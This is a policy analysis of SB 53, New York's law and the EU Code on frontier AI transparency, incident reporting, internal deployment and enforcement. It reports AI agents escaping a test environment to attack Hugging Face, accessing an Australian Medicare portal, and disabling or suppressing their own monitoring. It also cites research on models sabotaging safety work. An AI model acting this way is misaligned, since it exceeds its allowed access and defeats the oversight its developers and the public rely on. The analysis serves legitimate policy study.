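A justification can satisfy SB 53 while giving readers very little information. When Anthropic revised the risk tiers in its legal document in March 2026, it said the change was "to better align with our evolving threat models and capability assessments", which doesn't show whether the tiers became stricter or looser. Comparing the two texts would normally settle this, but Anthropic has removed the three earlier versions from the site where it hosts the document, and Zhu, who searched for every version, could not retrieve them. The company does keep all the old versions of its voluntary policy online.

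SB 53 does not require developers to keep superseded frameworks public. If Anthropic broke a promise in April 2026, for example, the March version of its framework would be the one that applied. The Attorney General could demand a copy of that version, but a journalist or outside researcher could not.

Zhu proposes requiring companies to list each material change to a commitment and state whether it tightens or loosens the commitment, in a form that readers can check against the text. A redline, which is a copy with every edit marked, would do most of this with little effort. Anthropic publishes one for most revisions of its voluntary policy, though not for version 3.0. Zhu tested the redline of the next revision, which made five material changes. The redline showed all five, while the changelog and version history together failed to identify two of them. Even the redline did not make clear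 whether those two changes were tighter or looser, so the company would still have to state the direction. Readers most need a list after a complete rewrite, when a redline would be almost unreadable.

The duty would have to include keeping old versions online, or nobody could check the list. The company would still decide which changes were material unless the law defined the word, and Zhu's six kinds of change would be a reasonable starting point for a definition. In Europe, the AI Office receives every update and could compare versions without new legislation.

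A list would show when a company weakened its framework, but wouldn't prevent the change. Gallagher objects that the laws don't stop companies from loosening their commitments. Banning this outright would be a mistake, because some early thresholds were badly designed, and a company that could never relax a promise would make as few as possible. SB 53 lets a company change its framework first and publish the change within 30 days. Legislators could instead require it to publish a weaker threshold 30 days before applying it, so that outside experts and the Attorney General's office could object before the company released a model under the new rule.

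## Reports on new models, internal use and safety incidents

A framework describes how a developer plans to handle catastrophic risk. To judge the plan, readers also need to know what the developer found when it tested a particular model and what went wrong afterwards. SB 53 requires three kinds of report on these matters, only one of which is public. New York's law requires the same three, with DFS replacing Cal OES as the recipient, and the EU has its own versions.

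| Report | Who must write it | When | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency report | All frontier developers, but only large ones must cover risk | Before or at release | Everyone |
| Internal-use summary | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Cal OES or DFS |
| Critical safety incident report | All frontier developers | Within 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York | Cal OES or DFS, which may pass it to other officials |
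| EU Model Report | Signatories with systemic-risk models | By the time the model goes on the EU market | AI Office, with a public summary where necessary |
| EU serious-incident report | Signatories with systemic-risk models | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

### Transparency reports at release

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The text of SB 53 in AGORA lists seven items that all developers must include: the developer's website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages it supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. An ordinary product page would contain most of this, and none of it concerns catastrophic risk. A developer with less than $500 million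 in revenue can therefore release a model above the compute threshold without having to publish any test of its dangers.

Large frontier developers must also summarize the catastrophic risk assessments they made under their frameworks, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took to meet the frameworks' requirements. They can put all the required information in a system card, the technical document that large developers usually publish with a new model.

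A company's report has to summarise only the assessments it made under its framework, so a company that promised few assessments has little to report. If no outsiders tested the model, the company only has to say so. The act encourages developers to match industry best practice in these reports but expressly does not require it.

A company "deploys" a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, so releasing it to a few chosen customers counts. Giving the model to outsiders mainly to develop or evaluate it does not count, and neither does using it in-house. A company could therefore use its most capable model for its own research for a year without having to publish a report on it.

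### One system card checked against the list

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex five weeks after SB 53 took effect. The table compares the model's system card with the four summaries that only large developers must provide.

| Required summary | What the card contains |
|---|---|
| Risk assessments | Three cyber tests, tests of skill at AI research, and substitutes for a proper test of long-range autonomy |
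| Results | Scores, such as 12 of 15 simulated network attacks completed, and High ratings for biology and, as a precaution, cybersecurity |
| Outside evaluators | Findings from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Irregular and Apollo Research |
| Other steps under the framework | Monitoring and identity checks to prevent misuse, 1,375 hours of attempts to defeat the main monitor, and a note on why OpenAI thought its full misalignment safeguards were unnecessary |

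The card covers all four subjects in far more detail than the law seems to demand. OpenAI could probably have met the same duty with a paragraph like this invented one:

> We assessed the model for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks under our framework and treated it as High for cybersecurity and biology. Three outside organisations took part in the testing. We applied the safeguards our framework requires.

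Each sentence answers one item on the list. The last sentence would be misleading if the Midas Project is right about what OpenAI's framework required, but an outsider would have had little reason to question it. The dispute over the model began with details that OpenAI chose to publish.

SB 53 does not require reports to include training compute, and the card omits it, so readers cannot tell whether the law required the report.

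### The EU's Model Reports

Besides reporting results, a signatory to the EU Code must use its Model Report to justify its conclusion that the model's systemic risks are acceptable, describe the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and explain how it decided to go ahead. If no independent outsider evaluated the model, the company must explain why. Under SB 53, by contrast, a company can summarise a worrying result and announce the release without explaining how the result affected its decision.

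Signatories to the Code must also keep the report current. For its most capable models on the market, a company must normally send the AI Office an update at least every six months, unless nothing has changed in what the model can do, how it tends to behave or what tools it can use. In California, a company does not have to update its transparency report after release unless it substantially modifies the model.

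European officials read the company's full reasoning, while readers in California depend on how much the company chooses to put in its system card. At present, American readers often get more than the law guarantees, because large developers were publishing long system cards before any law required them. Developers could shorten these cards without violating SB 53.

### What officials learn about internal use

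Developers usually use their newest models internally before releasing them to customers. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) warn that a model helping to build its successor could manipulate safety research, insert flaws into code or corrupt the next model's training data, and nobody outside the company would be able to notice.

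SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to send Cal OES a confidential summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use" every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets and reports to Cal OES in writing. Under the New York State Senate's S. 8828, the developer can only request a different schedule, and the DFS office has to agree.

The word "any" weakens the duty, because a company that made no assessment has nothing to summarise. However, a company's framework must describe how it assesses risk from internal use, and a company that promises such assessments has to carry them out. It can still choose how often and how thoroughly to do them.

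California also gives its officials little to do with the internal-use summaries. Cal OES must review the incident reports it receives from developers, but the act does not require anyone to read the summaries. Cal OES may pass incident reports and whistleblower reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. The clause that allows this does not mention the summaries, so it is unclear whether Cal OES could share an alarming one with those who could respond. The yearly public accounting covers only incidents.

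New York corrected part of this by allowing its DFS office to send the summaries to other government bodies and requiring it to consider sending them to the Attorney General where appropriate. But New York does not expressly require the office to review them either.

### What a useful summary would contain

Neither SB 53 nor the EU Code specifies what a developer should disclose about internal deployments, though the Code does require a Model Report to describe how the company uses the model, including "in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". Charnock and colleagues propose a list of questions to fill this gap. They define an internally deployed model by the work it does, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure, so the term also covers publicly available models.

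| Subject | What the company would disclose | What an official could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models relate to public ones, where they are far more capable, and their share of internal computing | Whether the company has a much stronger model than the public knows about, and how fast it is automating research |
| Usage | The tasks, how long models work without human steering, and the share of changes to the training process that human experts review | How far a fault could spread before a person noticed |
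| Safeguards | The monitoring in place, whether the company has tried to make a model fool it, and scores on misalignment tests | Whether anyone has checked that the monitoring works |
| Governance | Forbidden uses, who has access, and the planned response to worrying behaviour | Whether the company has decided in advance what would make it stop |

The usage questions would probably improve the summaries most. Two companies could both write that they "monitor internal agents closely", but at one, experts might review every change a model makes to the training process, while at the other, agents might work unsupervised for days and experts might review one change in twenty. An official could not tell the companies apart from that sentence, but could if both reported how long agents work unsupervised and what share of changes experts review.

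Companies have reasons to keep some of this secret. Disclosing the share of computing power used for internal models could reveal a new training run to competitors, who might speed up their own research in response. A description of the safeguards could help an attacker, or a misaligned model, get around them. Charnock and colleagues say companies could publish general summaries and give the sensitive details to regulators or trusted outsiders, sometimes after a delay. They suggest reporting benchmark scores at every major update to an internal model or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner, which would fit SB 53's default schedule.

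They are less convincing when they argue that a developer benefits from revealing worrying uses because it can then deal with those uses before they become incidents. A developer can fix a problem without telling Cal OES, and telling Cal OES creates a record that could later count against the developer. A developer that follows its lawyers' advice would probably send a short summary.

Even an honest summary contains only what the company knows. David Rein of METR spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities, which Anthropic could not have listed in a summary beforehand.

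The proposal also does not cover models that a company is testing, because they are not doing privileged work of the kind Charnock and colleagues describe. This gap became important in July 2026. SB 53 does not define internal use, so a company could argue that its summaries need not cover tests either.

### Which incidents count

The incident rules apply to all frontier developers, regardless of revenue. California and New York define a critical safety incident in the same four clauses.

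1. **Stolen or altered weights.** Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, modifies them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury. The theft alone is not enough. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the world's most capable model tomorrow, the developer would have no duty to report it under this clause until somebody got hurt.
2. **A catastrophe.** Harm results "from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". Since the act defines catastrophic risk by more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, the natural reading is that harm on that scale has to occur. A prosecutor could argue that a smaller harm of the same kind is enough, but the definition gives that argument little support.
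3. **Loss of control.** The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury. One injured person is enough. No amount of financial damage or stolen data is.
4. **Deception of the developer.** A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

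The fourth clause is the only one that does not require harm, and it applies only when a model deceives its own developer, not a customer or an outside company. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (September 2026) described the law as setting a high bar and covering only deaths, injuries and catastrophes that have actually happened. That description is accurate for the first three clauses but leaves out the fourth.

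The EU Code covers more. Under the AI Act, a serious incident includes a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. The Code also sets a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of model weights. The table applies both sets of rules to four invented events.

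| Event | California and New York | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| Spies copy a model's weights, and nobody has yet come to harm | Not reportable | Report within 5 days |
| A model escapes its developer's control and steals $20 million by hacking | Not reportable, because nobody is hurt and the loss is far below $1 billion | Report within 5 days if the breach is serious |
| A model follows a user's request and seriously injures one person | Not reportable, because the developer and user never lost control | Report within 15 days |
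| An agent doing ordinary coding work misleads staff so that it can switch off its monitoring | Reportable if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Unclear, because no outside harm has occurred |

The state laws are stricter only in the last row of the table. Officials would therefore receive quite different accounts of the same year under the three states' laws and the EU Code.

### When the deadline starts

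California gives developers 15 days from "discovering" an incident to report it. New York allows 72 hours from when the developer either determines that an incident has occurred or knows enough to reasonably believe that one has. Illinois also allows 72 hours. The EU Code gives a signatory 2 days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. The Code's periods start when the signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement.

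When a reporting deadline starts can matter more than how long it is. A company in California might argue that it had discovered an attack but had not yet discovered that the attack met the legal definition, and spend weeks deciding. New York's "reasonable belief" standard prevents this. None of the deadlines helps if a company does not look for incidents, because it then discovers none and the deadline never starts. SB 53 requires developers to describe in their frameworks how they identify incidents, but sets no standard for how well they must do so.

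California and New York both shorten the reporting period to 24 hours for an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The developer then reports to an authority suited to the danger, such as the police, and not necessarily to Cal OES or DFS. Neither law requires the developer to warn the people or organisations at risk.

Even a prompt report may contain little information. California's form has four parts: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. The developer may amend the report later but does not have to. An EU signatory must identify the model, the harm and the chain of events, and investigate the cause. It must then send further reports at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

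### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI agents escaped the test environment and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI said in a 21 July statement, quoted in Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*, that the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable prerelease model".

The first three clauses do not fit. Nobody has reported a death or an injury, and the known damage is far below $1 billion. The models carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, which are two of the causes in the definition of catastrophic risk, but the harm was too small to meet that definition. An event can therefore be the kind of failure the legislature had in mind without being a critical safety incident.

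That leaves the clause on deception, which raises three questions. One is whether the exception for evaluations applies. It probably does not, because it covers only an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deception of the developer to defeat its controls. OpenAI was running an evaluation with the models' usual refusals reduced, and could say that it had designed the test to bring out dangerous behaviour. But it was measuring how well the models could hack the test's own targets and did not intend them to leave the test environment.

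It is less clear whether the agents used "deceptive techniques" against OpenAI. They certainly defeated its controls, but that is not in itself deception. The clause could apply if the agents concealed their activity or gave their overseers a false account of it. It probably does not apply if they broke out while OpenAI was not watching. The company's logs would be the best evidence.

The remaining condition is that the behaviour demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI would struggle to deny this, since it called the attack "an unprecedented cyber incident". A cautious developer would have filed a report under the fourth clause, but one that wanted to file as little as possible could reasonably have argued that no clause applied, although a California State Assembly committee had said the mechanism was meant to ensure that officials track "severe or high-risk events".

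Some less dramatic events fit the clause better. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it had deployed internally were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press account of California's lawsuit. This happened outside a test, so the exception for tests designed to provoke such behaviour does not apply. If the agents hid what they were doing, and the behaviour was serious enough to raise the risk of a catastrophe, OpenAI had to report it within 15 days. Fifteen state attorneys general, in a letter from the Iowa Attorney General (2026), also cited press reports that monitoring systems had been disconnected in tests before July. Those incidents would be reportable only if the tests were not designed to provoke them.

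The attack also shows that the reporting deadline depends on the developer's own monitoring. According to the attorneys general, OpenAI worked out that its products were responsible only after Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and told the FBI. If OpenAI discovered the incident by 21 July, when it made its announcement, California's 15-day deadline would have fallen no later than 5 August. New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen no later than 24 July if its law had been in force. The more capable of the two models might have fallen outside New York's law, because the act applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state.

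### The Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. The California Attorney General's Office's lawsuit refers to unauthorised access to "foreign government databases storing sensitive health information", which probably include Medicare's.

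This event fits the state definitions even less well than the attack on Hugging Face. It may have been a loss of control, but exposing medical data is not bodily injury, and SB 53 does not count privacy breaches as catastrophic risk. California's law did not require OpenAI to report the event unless the agents deceived the company to evade its monitoring. The law's reporting duty covers any incident "pertaining to" a developer's frontier models and has no geographical limit, so the event's location would not exempt it.

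If the intrusion was a serious cybersecurity breach, the EU Code would have required OpenAI to report it within five days of learning of the access. OpenAI learned of it in August, so the deadline would have passed before 10 September. OpenAI could have argued, however, that the Code did not cover an intrusion in Australia.

If the event had also been reportable in California and New York, OpenAI's notice to Australia on 10 September would have met California's 15-day deadline only if OpenAI had learned of the access on or after 26 August. It would have missed New York's 72-hour deadline if OpenAI had learned of the access at any time in August. But these deadlines apply to telling state officials. The Australian government had the most urgent need to know, and neither state's law would have required OpenAI to tell it unless lives were at risk.

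The Medicare event is a more revealing test of reporting laws than the Hugging Face attack. Hugging Face detected the intruder itself and told the public, so officials would have heard about the attack without a reporting law. In the Medicare case, OpenAI knew something that the victim apparently did not, and a duty to report is most valuable in that situation. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* found that AI companies often took weeks or months to disclose such breakouts, and sometimes did so only after outside researchers had found them.

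### What Cal OES has received

Cal OES has not published anything that establishes whether OpenAI filed a report on either event. Its page for the law, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, links to a portal where developers and the public can submit reports in confidence, but gives no count of submissions. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, so journalists cannot obtain them through a records request.

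Members of the public can use the portal too, so Hugging Face or an outside researcher could have reported the July attack. Cal OES must review reports from developers but only "may" review reports from anyone else. This priority is strange because outsiders discovered some of the breakouts first.

The Attorney General's complaint suggests that the state knew little about these incidents. In it, he says OpenAI "recently admitted" to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and he accuses the company of refusing to give detailed information about all the incidents it knows of. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. He would hardly have needed subpoenas to learn the number if incident reports had already given the state a full account. Most of the cases probably did not have to be reported, because a loss of control that injures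 nobody is reportable only if it involved deception.

From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must send the legislature and the governor an annual summary of incidents. It must anonymise and combine the information, and leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. New York's first equivalent summary is due a year later and must also include any recommended changes to the law.

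California's summary will be hard to interpret. A count of zero for 2026 will mainly reflect how narrow the definition of an incident is, because OpenAI alone has acknowledged dozens of losses of control in testing. If the summary lists several incidents, readers will not know which companies were involved or whether the reports cover the events they have read about. Because the law covers so few developers, Cal OES may also have to remove most of the detail to keep the companies anonymous. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie report led by Scott Singer, includes getting enough information on serious incidents to government among California's remaining tasks. Governor Newsom's expert panel has since proposed wider reporting and a 48-hour deadline, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026).

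### Confidentiality and candour

There are good reasons to keep incident reports confidential. A detailed account of how an agent escaped could help an attacker before other developers have fixed the same weakness. A company that expects publicity will also be more reluctant to classify an event as reportable.

But the Massachusetts toxic-use plans were frank partly because they were not binding, as well as being confidential. SB 53 keeps incident reports from the public but not from the officials who might punish the company. The act lets the Attorney General pass incident reports on, which implies that he can see them, and a report that describes a failure may be evidence that the company broke its framework. Confidentiality under SB 53 therefore removes public pressure but leaves the risk of punishment, which is the main reason for a company to say little.

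American pilots can report their own mistakes to a programme that NASA runs, and the aviation regulator generally does not fine them for unintentional violations that they report promptly. SB 53 offers developers no similar protection. Extending it to companies would be risky, since a developer could report a reckless test to escape the consequences, but a limited version for near misses might produce many more reports.

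The events of 2026 suggest that publicity had more effect than confidential reporting. OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, and fifteen attorneys general wrote to the company on 3 August, two days before California's deadline for a confidential report would have expired. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reported that the company asked the state in August to require monitoring for serious incidents during training and evaluation. On 16 September, OpenAI published a framework for disclosing incidents, in which it promised to lean towards openness "even when significance is uncertain". The company may have wanted to influence rules it expected anyway, but it took both steps after public criticism, and the law required neither.

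Publicity has a weakness too, because it works only on incidents that become known. A company publicly criticized for one incident has a reason to keep quiet about the next, and the complaint accuses OpenAI of doing this even under subpoena. Mandatory reports are therefore still necessary, and they have to cover events like the Medicare access.

A state could also publish the company's name, the date and a one-sentence description soon after each incident, and keep the technical account confidential until developers had fixed the weakness. OpenAI's announcement of 21 July contained little more than that, and that was enough to prompt questions from customers, investors and officials. SB 53 allows a developer to publish such a notice but does not require one. The annual summary is not a substitute, because it omits the company's name and may appear up to a year after the incident.

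## Who checks compliance and what a breach costs

If the EU's AI Office doubts a developer's report, it can demand the underlying documents and test the model. California's Attorney General can issue a subpoena and, if the response is unsatisfactory, go to court. New York's law has no enforceable requirements until 1 January 2027.

### Access to unpublished material

| | California | New York, from January 2027 | EU |
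|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives unpublished reports | Cal OES: incident reports and internal-use summaries | DFS: the same two | AI Office: full frameworks, Model Reports and incident reports |
| Who can demand more | Attorney General, by subpoena | DFS, by writing rules; Attorney General, in an investigation | AI Office, by formal request |
| Who can test the model | No one | No one | AI Office or experts it appoints |
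| Who can order stronger safeguards | A court, under older laws | A court, under older laws | AI Office |
| Who seeks or imposes the fine | Attorney General, in court | Attorney General, in court | European Commission |

Under Articles 91 to 93 of the EU AI Act, the AI Office can request documents from any provider of a general-purpose model, including Meta, which refused to sign the Code. If doubts remain, the office can evaluate the model and request access to its API or source code. It can then require the provider to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. A provider that sends misleading information or refuses access risks the same fine as one that breaks a safety duty. The Commission has held these powers only since 2 August 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how readily it will use them.

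Experts disagree about how much SB 53 lets the government check companies' claims. In the Carnegie report, Singer and colleagues write that the Californian approach "empowers government bodies to verify industry claims", while ARI finds no systematic way to do so. The act's text mostly supports ARI's view. Cal OES receives reports, but the act gives it no power to inspect a company or demand the evidence behind a report. The Attorney General can demand evidence under general investigative powers that predate SB 53.

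His investigation of OpenAI shows how far those powers go when a company is slow to answer. He served a subpoena at the end of September and filed a complaint about seven weeks later. The complaint describes OpenAI's response as "just a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications with outsiders (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). OpenAI says it has engaged constructively, and no court has ruled on whether its answers were adequate. In Europe, an incomplete answer could itself have led to a fine.

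Neither state has a large staff to check compliance. The California Attorney General's Office lists eight lawyers besides Bonta on the complaint, and the office also handles consumer fraud and privacy. Cal OES has at least one specialist, Michael Chen, who helped write the Carnegie report. New York's office has steadier funding because DFS can charge developers for its running costs. It could hire people who understand model testing without asking the legislature for more money each year, although the act does not expressly authorize them to do any testing.

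California also has a financial interest in the companies it polices. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites an August report that AI companies had attracted $366 billion in venture capital to the state in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. The money helped turn a state budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta sued OpenAI anyway, but he is an elected official, and a successor could give the budget more weight.

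### Fines compared with revenue

Axios' *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026) relied on unnamed sources, so the figure is uncertain. It projects current income over a full year. At that rate OpenAI takes in about $133,000 a minute ($70 billion ÷ 525,600 minutes), and the time it needs to earn a fine is:

minutes = fine ÷ $133,000

The table compares OpenAI with a company that only just meets the state laws' revenue test. It assumes that a euro is worth $1.15.

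| Maximum penalty | OpenAI, at $70 billion a year | Company with $500 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million: California, and a first violation in New York | 7.5 minutes | 17.5 hours |
| $3 million: later violations in New York | 22.5 minutes | 2.2 days |
| €15 million: EU fixed amount | 2.2 hours | 12.6 days |
| 3% of worldwide turnover: EU | 11 days ($2.1 billion) | 11 days ($15 million) |

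The EU maximum is €15 million or 3% of annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the €15 million applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. For larger companies, the maximum always equals about 11 days of turnover, whereas the American maximum is fixed and matters less as a company grows. The Commission would use OpenAI's turnover for the previous financial year, which was much lower than $70 billion, so a fine imposed in 2026 would be well under $2.1 billion. Comparing fines with revenue also understates their burden, because a company that spends most of its income on computing has much less money to spare.

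If a court counted a missing safeguard as a new violation every day for six months, California's maximum penalty would come to about $182 million (182 × $1 million), which OpenAI would earn in a little under a day.

The older laws in Bonta's suit have even smaller penalties but stronger remedies. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The suit names two defendants. The total would be $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500) if the court counted each of the 80 losses of control that OpenAI has admitted as one violation, and $85 million if it counted each of the 17,000 "attacker actions" that Hugging Face recorded. No court has decided how to count the violations.

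The rest of the claim could cost OpenAI far more. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its business practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. SB 53 provides only for civil penalties. Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, has said it was a mistake for it not to cover the Hugging Face attack, as Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

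A $1 million fine does little to deter the largest developers. A court judgment that a company broke its own safety promises could still drive away customers and staff, but the state must first find the breach.

### Whistleblowers

Employees can see things that regulators in California and New York have no routine right to see. Under SB 53, no frontier developer may prevent a "covered employee" from reporting certain dangers or punish one who does. According to the law firm ZwillGen, the employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities endanger public health or safety, or that the developer has broken the act.

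The act's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so it may not protect an ordinary engineer who notices that someone has switched off a monitoring system. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought.

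Summaries of the act disagree about whether it protects contractors from retaliation. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* includes them among the people protected. But the act's definition mentions only employees, and Newsom's panel recommended in November 2026 that the state extend protection to contractors and former employees, according to CalMatters. The panel would have had little reason to recommend this if those groups were already covered. Outside testers and people who have recently resigned are often the most willing to speak, because they don't depend on the company for a career.

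The act protects employees who take concerns to the Attorney General, federal authorities, or managers or colleagues with the power to act on them. It does not cover disclosures to reporters, who uncovered much of what the public learned about OpenAI's testing in 2026. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for concerns. From January 2027, the Attorney General must publish anonymised information each year on reports from covered employees, which should show whether anyone uses the new protection.

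A vague framework gives whistleblowers less to report. If a company promises 200 hours of outside testing and the testers get only 50, an employee can report that to the Attorney General. If the company promises only "appropriate" testing, the employee would have to argue that 50 hours was inappropriate or that so little testing endangered the public, and a careful lawyer might advise against reporting it.

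### Watchdogs, the press and fifteen attorneys general

Outsiders have found most of the suspected breaches so far. The Midas Project raised the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex by comparing two public documents. Such comparisons take few resources, but they work only if the company publishes both a definite promise and an account of what it did. A watchdog also cannot compel a company to reply.

Officials depend heavily on the press, as a letter to OpenAI on 3 August 2026 shows. The Iowa Attorney General and fourteen colleagues, all Republicans, wrote that their account rested on "public reporting". They cited Reuters, the BBC, Hugging Face's technical timeline and OpenAI's own posts. None of their states has a frontier AI transparency law, so they relied on consumer protection and data privacy statutes, which they said OpenAI may have broken.

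They asked OpenAI to preserve eleven categories of documents, including records of every earlier intrusion by its models and every concern about the safety of its testing. They warned that courts could penalise it for destroying evidence. They also demanded that it protect staff who reported unlawful or harmful activity, a protection that would cover many more people than SB 53 does. They asked it to stop all internal tests that prompt models to attempt advanced hacking until it could show that it ran them safely.

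SB 53 gives California no power to order such a halt, and the letter did not order one. To force a halt, the fifteen states would have had to sue and persuade a judge. Their request was also debatable as safety policy, because a developer that never tests a model's hacking ability cannot tell whether the model is dangerous. It would have been better to demand monitored tests in a properly isolated environment.

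The letter's main value was probably the instruction to keep records. Under an ordinary disclosure law, a developer decides what to write down and what to publish, but once litigation is likely, deleting an embarrassing email is itself a risk. The offices behind the letter may not stay united. Democrats won the attorney general's offices in Iowa, Kansas and Texas in November, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

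### Independent auditors

Illinois is the only state that has passed a law requiring large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor. They must do so every year from 1 January 2028. California does not yet require developers to hire auditors, but Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes two recently signed laws on AI auditing. SB 813 sets up a system of independent verification organisations that can assess AI models for safety. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

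In September, after the summer's hacking incidents, Newsom ordered agencies to speed up both laws. The order also revived the idea of a shutdown power from the bill he vetoed in 2024 (Kuang 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). On 18 November his expert panel recommended that the state set baseline safety standards and require independent testing during a model's training, development and deployment. The plan closely resembles an earlier proposal for licensed private regulators by Gillian Hadfield, one of the panel's four members.

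The panel tried to address the usual weakness of audits, which is that the audited company pays the auditor. Rif Saurous of METR told a state senate hearing in October that evaluators are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with companies so that the companies will keep working with them. An evaluator that publishes a harsh report may lose access to the next model. The panel recommended that California license auditors, revoke the licences of those that lose their independence or expertise, and consider having officials assign auditors to companies. Assignment would reduce the pressure most, since a developer could no longer reward a lenient auditor with more work. But the state would need to know which auditors are competent, and only a few organisations have tested frontier models.

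California might pass AI safety legislation soon. *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* (Saxena) reported in late November that Newsom's administration had drafted legislation and wanted it passed before he left office. Legislators were due back on 7 December. Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to act in January if they do not finish, and that AVERI, a non-profit that works on auditing frontier AI, has urged Newsom to call a special session. The legislation was still a proposal as of early December.

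### OpenAI's request for a stricter law

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. On 21 August 2026, a month after it disclosed the Hugging Face attack, it asked California to strengthen the law. It wanted developers to monitor new models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems, and to meet stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

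Darren Kimura, who runs AI Squared, a seller of AI control systems, suspects that such rules would also protect OpenAI from competition. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), he says the cost of staff, technology and internal committees would fall hardest on smaller developers and could create a regulatory "moat". OpenAI itself used this argument a year earlier in a letter to Newsom, writing that "large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot". It also says its own new safeguards have caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

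How much the proposal would hurt start-ups depends on which developers it covers. If it applied only to large frontier developers, as the framework duty does, a company with less than $500 million in revenue would be exempt. The proposal would mainly affect Google, Meta, xAI and Anthropic, which can afford it. Kimura's warning would matter more if the state applied the rules to every frontier developer, as it does with incident reports, though a company that can pay for a training run of more than 10^26 operations is not a typical start-up.

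Both measures in the proposal would make developers do more themselves, but neither would give an outsider access to the results. That omission matters more than OpenAI's motives. A company could monitor its models closely, discover an escape and still decide that the law did not require a report. Kimura thinks the safeguards may be both necessary and an advantage for OpenAI, which seems right. California could adopt them, keep the revenue threshold and add an auditor.

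### What an audit of a vague framework can establish

Gallagher warns that an auditor can hold a company only to its own framework. If that framework promises only that a safety team will set thresholds using methods it considers appropriate, the auditor would confirm that the team exists, that it set thresholds and that it used some method. The company could pass even if its thresholds were so high that no model could reach them. Such an audit could be worse than none, because customers might trust the company more after it passed.

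But an auditor who can read internal records may find more than this. OpenAI's legal document, for example, rules out deploying a model with unacceptable risk but never defines an acceptable level. An auditor could read the minutes of the meeting that approved a release and learn whether OpenAI's staff had called the risk unacceptable. An auditor could also record which safeguards the company considered "appropriate" for each model, so that the next auditor would notice if they became weaker.

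In American meat plants, reviewers found serious faults when they examined the safety plans themselves as well as whether workers followed them. Auditors in Illinois will therefore be much more useful if the law lets them criticise a company's framework as well as its conduct. They should at least be able to report that a promise is too vague to check. New York's deleted clause on checkable protocols would have given auditors a standard for judging that.

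### What tests cannot verify

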